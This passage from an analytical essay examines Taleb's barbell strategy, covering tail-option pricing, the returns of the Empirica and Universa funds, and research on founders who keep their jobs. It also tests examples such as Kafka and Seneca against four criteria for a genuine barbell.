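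An option's owner may profit even if the extreme move never comes. Option prices depend on how volatile traders expect the market to be, and Taleb wrote that expected volatility had quadrupled at least six times in 25 years. When it quadruples, an option 15 standard deviations away becomes about 3,300 times as valuable. The speculator Victor Niederhoffer went bust when options he had sold rose in price, even though they expired worthless a few weeks later.

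Ilmanen replied that he had not recommended selling insurance, and that his article had stressed the sharp losses that sellers suffer in bad times. The two agreed on more than the tone of the exchange suggests, since Taleb conceded that options close to the current market price are "patently expensive" and said that he used to sell them. The dispute is mainly about remote options. If Taleb is right that a few decades of data are too short to show that these are overpriced, the same data can't show that they are cheap.

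More recent evidence is more favorable to buyers. In *The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium*, Dew-Becker and Giglio (2025) studied options on American share indexes, using data starting in August 1987, two months before the crash. They measured alpha, the average return left after allowing for exposure to the overall market. Buyers' alpha was strongly negative historically, but it has been indistinguishable from zero since about 2010. They attribute the change to lower trading frictions and to dealers carrying less of the risk and therefore charging less for it.

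An alpha of zero means that buyers paid roughly a fair price. That is better than Ilmanen found, but Taleb needs the options to be underpriced. A fairly priced put option, which gives the right to sell at a set price, would still lose money on average because it is a bet against a market that usually rises. The study's main examples also include puts with a set price only 5 percent below the market price, while Taleb's comment was about much more remote options.

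### The record of the funds

Taleb and the trader Mark Spitznagel founded the firm Empirica in 1999, and its Kurtosis fund bought put options to profit from crashes. According to Institutional Investor's *Universa’s Mark Spitznagel Spreads His Wings*, an investor letter gave the fund's returns as 56.86 percent in 2000, −8.39 percent in 2001, −13.81 percent in 2002 and −3.92 percent in 2003. Over the four years the fund gained 19 percent in total, but someone who invested at the start of 2001 would have lost 24 percent by the end of 2003. Such a fund is only the risky end of a barbell, so these returns don't show how a whole barbell would have done.

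The magazine also reports an annualized return of 9.90 percent as of 2003, but the four figures compound to about 4.4 percent a year over four years, or 5.6 percent if the last figure covers only January and February 2003, as some contributors to Wikipedia's *Talk:Empirica Capital* argued. The shorter period would also help explain why *Nassim Taleb's Black Swan* (Tavakoli, 2009) cites a Wall Street Journal report of small gains in 2003 and 2004.

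As a rough approximation of a full barbell, suppose an investor kept 90 percent in cash at 3 percent interest and 10 percent in Kurtosis, and restored the split each year. From 2000 to 2002, the investor would have gained 11.9 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for cash alone. Without the good year of 2000, the gain over the next two years would have been 3.2 percent, compared with 6.1 percent for cash.

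The loss in 2001 is surprising, since the attacks of September 11 were the kind of shock the fund was meant to profit from. People familiar with the fund told Institutional Investor that it kept buying puts after the attacks instead of cashing in. Taleb did not dispute this, and said that some clients had wanted more protection while volatility was exploding. Holding options does little good if the owner spends the gains on more options at high prices.

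Spitznagel's next firm, Universa, which Taleb advised, did much better in the 2008 crisis. Patterson (2008) reported in *October Pain Was 'Black Swan' Gain* that its funds rose 65 to 115 percent that October while keeping more than 90 percent of their assets in cash or similar holdings. In late September, Universa had paid 90 cents each for puts that would pay off if the S&P 500 share index fell from about 1,200 to below 850 within a month. It sold most of them in October for more than $55 each. An investor told Institutional Investor that the funds gained 120 percent in 2008 as a whole, and they then lost about 4 percent in each of the next two years. At that rate, it would take about 19 quiet years to use up the gain.

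In the second edition of *The Black Swan*, Taleb combined the good years of 2000 and 2008 to argue that the strategy would have earned a triple-digit return over the decade. The arithmetic is plausible, but no investor could have stayed in the funds throughout, because Empirica had closed by 2005 and Universa did not open until 2007. An investor would also have had to sit through several losing years in a row, and many people would probably have sold before the crash.

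Later crashes brought large gains again. In *How to trade like the investor who made $1bn in a day*, *Risk.net* put Universa's return for the first quarter of 2020 at 4,144 percent. That percentage depends on which sum the gain is divided by. In 2011, the cash in Universa's accounts was no more than 1 to 10 percent of the assets its clients were protecting, so a huge return on the cash could mean a much smaller return on a client's whole portfolio. AQR warned in *Portfolio Protection?* (2020) that the hedges with the largest gains in a crash probably lose most or all of the money in them during good times, "perhaps many times over". AQR sells competing strategies, but its warning is consistent with what Taleb expects of remote options.

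HFR (2026) reported that its index of long-volatility funds, which gain when markets become more turbulent, rose by 2.4 percent in March 2026, when the conflict with Iran and a jump in oil prices shook the markets. Hedge funds overall fell by 2.8 percent that month. The long-volatility funds provided protection in March, but whether it was worth buying depends on what investors had paid for it in the quiet months before.

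## Careers, Seneca and other examples outside finance

A brokerage statement shows an investor how much money is in cash and how much is in bets. Nobody gets such a statement for a career or a philosophy of life, so it is easy to call something a barbell when it only resembles one. The argument for the financial barbell suggests four tests:

1. The safe part survives if the risky part fails.
2. The possible loss has a limit that the person knows in advance.
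3. The possible gain is large and open-ended.
4. The two parts do not fail together.

A portfolio with 90 percent in Treasury bills and 10 percent in a wide range of options passes all four tests, as long as the bills keep their value. Taleb's other examples do less well.

### Steady jobs and hidden risk

Taleb leads up to the barbell in chapter 13 of *The Black Swan* by comparing two kinds of work. Until the 1990s a job at IBM seemed very stable, but an employee who lost it faced "a total void", because they were no longer fit for anything else. Consultants' earnings rise and fall with their clients' earnings, yet Taleb thinks consultants are less likely to starve, since their skills match demand. *Antifragile* similarly contrasts an office worker with a taxi driver.

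A steady income is weak evidence that a job is safe. IBM had avoided layoffs for decades before it cut tens of thousands of jobs in the early 1990s. Until then, an employee who judged the risk of a layoff from experience would have put it near zero.

A consultant with many clients can be less likely than an employee to lose much of their income at once. Suppose an employee has a 10 percent chance of losing their job in a given year, while a consultant has ten equal clients who each have a 10 percent chance of leaving. Both lose a tenth of their income on average. If the clients decide independently, the consultant has a 65 percent chance of losing at least one, which makes their income look less secure, but only a 0.16 percent chance of losing half or more.

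In a recession, however, many of the consultant's clients may leave at once. Ride-hailing apps similarly took passengers from all taxi drivers at the same time. The consultant's protection is ordinary diversification, which Taleb distrusts when one event can hit everything. Limited working hours also cap the consultant's gains. So neither the consultant nor the IBM employee has a barbell, and Taleb doesn't claim that they do. But the IBM example complicates his career advice, because the secure job he recommends as a safe end may turn out to be like the one at IBM.

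### A secure job with something speculative beside it

In *Antifragile*, Taleb favours combining a secure, undemanding job with writing or research. GuruFocus' *Nassim Taleb's Portfolio Approach* (2019) mentions two of his examples: Franz Kafka, who worked for an insurance company while writing fiction, and Taleb himself, who was a trader by day and a scholar in his free time.

Kafka's arrangement comes close to a real barbell. His salary did not depend on his books, he lost only some evenings if a story failed, and there was no limit to how well one could do. But this only worked with the right job. Kafka left his first insurance employer after less than a year because the long hours left him little time to write, and moved to a public institute where the working day ended in the early afternoon. Tuberculosis later interfered with both his job and his writing, the kind of shared failure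 the last test is meant to catch, but the institute gave him a pension. Kafka himself saw little of the gain, because he published only a small part of his work and most of his fame came after he died in 1924.

The writer also has to be able to keep the job whatever they write. In a table for Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011), Taleb classed the reputations of academics and corporate executives as fragile and that of a postal employee as robust. An offensive novel might end an executive's career, but a postal employee would probably keep their job.

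The safe and speculative parts of a barbell can also come one after the other. In chapter 11 of *Antifragile*, Taleb describes a friend who built a secure career as a book editor and left it after about a decade for something speculative. Taleb calls this a true barbell because the friend could return to editing if the new venture failed. His return would depend on publishers still wanting him, which becomes less certain the longer he stays away.

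### Founders who keep their jobs

People who start a business while keeping a job provide better evidence than famous writers, because researchers can follow large numbers of them, including those who fail. *Hybrid Entrepreneurship* (Folta, Delmar and Wennberg, 2010) found that such founders account for a significant share of entrepreneurial activity.

*Should I Quit My Day Job?* (Raffiee and Feng, 2014) compares people who went straight from a job into full-time self-employment with people who first ran the business alongside a job. The data come from a long-running American survey of people who were 14 to 22 years old in 1979, and the survival analysis covers 1,093 people and 2,198 periods of full-time self-employment between 1994 and 2008. The rate at which those still self-employed stopped (the hazard of exit) was 33.3 percent lower for people who had kept a job at first, after controlling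 for education, income, industry and other characteristics.

Inc.'s *Don't Quit Your Day Job* (2021) reported this as a study of over 5,000 entrepreneurs in which those who kept their jobs were 33 percent less likely to fail. The figure of 5,000 probably comes from a separate sample of 5,299 employees, whom Raffiee and Feng followed to see who would start a business at all. Also, a hazard that is 33 percent lower does not make failure 33 percent less likely overall. If half of the people who quit their jobs at once have given up their businesses by a certain date, a hazard one-third lower means that 37 percent of those who kept their jobs have done so, which is about a quarter fewer.

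Selection is a bigger problem. The survival analysis leaves out everyone who started a business on the side and gave it up without leaving their job. Suppose two groups of 100 people start equally good businesses, and in each group 30 businesses fail in the first year and 14 in the second. If one group works full-time from the start, 30 percent fail in their first full-time year. If the other group keeps their jobs for the first year, only the 70 with surviving businesses go full-time, and 14 of them, or 20 percent, fail in their first full-time year. The second group's failure rate is a third lower even though its businesses were no better.

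Raffiee and Feng tested for unobserved differences between the two kinds of founders and found no sign of them. They think it unlikely that those who kept their jobs had chosen better ideas beforehand. But their own theory includes sorting good businesses from bad ones, because a side business gives its founder the option to go full-time, and the founder does so only if early results are promising. This helps founders, since the 30 people whose side businesses fail still have a salary, but it doesn't show that keeping a job makes any particular business more likely to succeed.

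Newer research from Norway found a small difference in the opposite direction. *Trading wage jobs for dreams* (Kritskaya Lindelid and Nair, 2024) used tax records to compare 4,775 people who had owned a firm for at least a year before it became their main employer with 4,775 similar people who had switched immediately. The first period of self-employment was about two months shorter for those who switched gradually, according to the study's coefficients. *Staged Entry to Self-Employment* (Kritskaya and Kolvereid, 2021) had also found that gradual entrants in Norway stayed self-employed for less time.

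The tax records don't show why people stopped. Kritskaya Lindelid and Nair suggest that gradual entrants keep comparing their firm with other opportunities, and may leave even a profitable one for a better job. Among those who later became self-employed again, 70 percent of the gradual entrants returned to the same firm, compared with 61 percent of the others. Someone who goes back to a salary and keeps the firm for later has hardly failed, and may be using the barbell as Taleb intended.

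Survival is a poor measure of a barbell, because its owner expects most bets to fail and hopes for one enormous gain. Mohammadi and Rodriguez-Garnica (2025), in *We Own What You Think*, come closer to measuring the large gains. They studied *Alcatel v. Brown*, an American court ruling that strengthened employers' claims to own employees' side projects in states without laws against such claims. A founder whose employer can claim the invention has a limited loss but no open-ended gain. After the ruling, venture capitalists made fewer and smaller investments in those states, and fewer of the investments ended in a successful exit, such as a sale of the company.

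Keeping a job while starting a business doesn't always limit the loss, because a founder who personally guarantees a business loan may owe far more than they put in. The job also takes time and energy from the business. *Hybrid entrepreneurship and entrepreneurs' well-being* (2025) argues that competing demands make it harder for part-time founders to learn the skills that would protect their well-being once they go full-time.

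### Seneca's wealth

Seneca was a Stoic philosopher and one of the richest men in Rome. In chapter 10 of *Antifragile*, Taleb asks how Seneca could own a fortune without living in fear of losing it. Taleb assumes that success leaves people with more to lose than to gain.

Taleb says that Seneca used mental exercises to write off his possessions, and that he often set out on journeys with little more than he would have had after a shipwreck. Suppose that gaining a thousand coins would add 1 to a rich man's happiness and losing a thousand would subtract 3. An even chance of either lowers his happiness by 1 on average. If he has already written off the money, the loss subtracts nothing and the same gamble adds 0.5 on average, provided he still enjoys the gain. Seneca still kept his wealth, which included several hundred tables with ivory legs. Taleb concludes that "Seneca wanted the upside from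 fate" and sees nothing wrong with that.

Seneca's own writings partly support Taleb's reading of him. He opens Letter 87 by saying he was shipwrecked before he boarded, and describes a two-day trip with a friend, very few slaves and a mattress on the ground. But he admits he blushed whenever grander travellers passed his farm cart, and took this as a sign that he still had progress to make. In *On the Happy Life*, he writes that a wise man does not love wealth but prefers to have it, which is close to Taleb's reading.

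Stoic doctrine fits less well. The Stoics held that virtue is the only good. They called wealth and health "preferred indifferents", meaning things that are reasonable to choose but add nothing to happiness. A Stoic can say "I lost nothing" after a shipwreck because the cargo was never a good, but by the same reasoning a windfall is not a good either. In the example, both the 3 and the 1 become 0. This makes the Stoic robust, and Taleb himself says that the usual reading of Stoicism leads to robustness. Seneca does argue that wealth gives a wise man more scope for virtues such as generosity, but that is much less than an open-ended gain. Taleb seems to have largely invented the man who feels gains but not losses.

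The exercise isn't a barbell by the four tests either. It limits how much a loss hurts but not the loss itself, so a real shipwreck would have left Seneca's household just as poor. It also involves no small, separate stake. Taleb's own comparison to buying insurance is more accurate.

### Seneca's withdrawal

In chapter 11, Taleb says that Seneca was active and adventurous first, and then withdrew to write and meditate, instead of mixing the two. He calls this a "serial barbell" and says that Montaigne, the French essayist, did the same. Neither life divides so neatly, since Seneca wrote *On Clemency* while he was advising the emperor Nero, and Montaigne became mayor of Bordeaux after publishing the first edition of his *Essays*.

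Seneca's retirement was not safe, either. According to the Roman historian Tacitus, he asked Nero for permission to retire in 62 AD and offered to give back his fortune. Nero refused, and Seneca withdrew from public life as far as he could. Three years later, Nero accused him of joining a conspiracy and ordered him to kill himself. The danger came from his years at court, and living quietly did not remove it. A quiet period planned for later cannot limit the losses from an earlier gamble. Seneca took his risks first, whereas Taleb's friend the editor already had a profession to fall back on when he took his.

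### The rock star and the gossip magazine

Chapter 11's title, *Never Marry the Rock Star*, refers to an example about mating. Taleb suggests that a female in a seemingly monogamous species may pair with a reliable provider, whom he calls the accountant, and occasionally mate with a more exciting male, the rock star. The accountant helps to raise the young, and the rock star may supply better genes. But the accountant may leave if he finds out, so the risky part of the barbell can destroy the safe part. The number of young she can have also limits the gain, although an unusually successful son might have many of his own.

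Taleb's reading advice has even less to do with the original argument. He recommends "trashy gossip magazines and classics" and nothing middlebrow. A gossip magazine offers an hour's amusement at most, with no chance of a large gain. If either offers a large gain, it is the classics, but they are the safe choice because generations of readers have tested them. An obscure new book would be a better risky choice, since it takes a few hours to read and might occasionally change how someone thinks.

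Taleb also advises talking to students, cab drivers and gardeners or to the very best scholars, but never to mediocre, career-minded academics. This conflicts with chapter 13 of *The Black Swan*, where he tells readers to go to parties because a chance remark may start new research. Nobody knows beforehand who will make the useful remark, and it might well be a mediocre academic. Going to parties passes the tests for the barbell's risky end, since it takes only an evening and the benefit could be enormous.

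### Whether the rule excludes anything

Taleb applies the barbell to so many examples that it risks fitting every life. If one extreme may follow another, nearly everyone who works and later retires has a barbell. Taleb also mentions the novelist Georges Simenon, who wrote for sixty days a year and spent the rest "doing nothing". Simenon alternated between extremes, but neither was obviously the safe part or the risky part.

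In *Antifragile*, Taleb's own rules for staying alive are too loose in a different way. He avoids smoking, sugar, motorcycles, bicycles in town, Eastern European mafias and planes without a professional pilot. Otherwise, he feels free to take all kinds of risks. Like his broader definition of the barbell, these rules guard against ruin but allow any number of moderate risks.

The four tests limit what can be called a barbell, as long as people apply them before they know the outcome. They exclude the IBM job, the gossip magazine and Seneca's retirement. Kafka's arrangement passes, with some reservations, as does a side business if the owner's savings aren't liable for its debts and the employer has no claim on the business. This makes the rule much narrower than Taleb's examples suggest.

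The barbell strategy is also a bad rule where moderation works best. If the skill gained from a day's piano practice grows with the square root of the hours, an hour a day for a week yields 7 units of skill, while seven hours on Sunday yields about 2.6. The payoff here is concave, the opposite of convex, so spreading the effort evenly beats going to extremes. Similarly, a diabetic who skips one day's insulin and doubles the next day's dose gets the right average but may die from either mistake.

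The barbell strategy does not suit some careers. Surgery is demanding, offers a good but limited income, and takes years of steady practice to do competently. A surgeon who treated the job as the undemanding, safe end of a barbell and saved their best energy for writing a novel would endanger patients.
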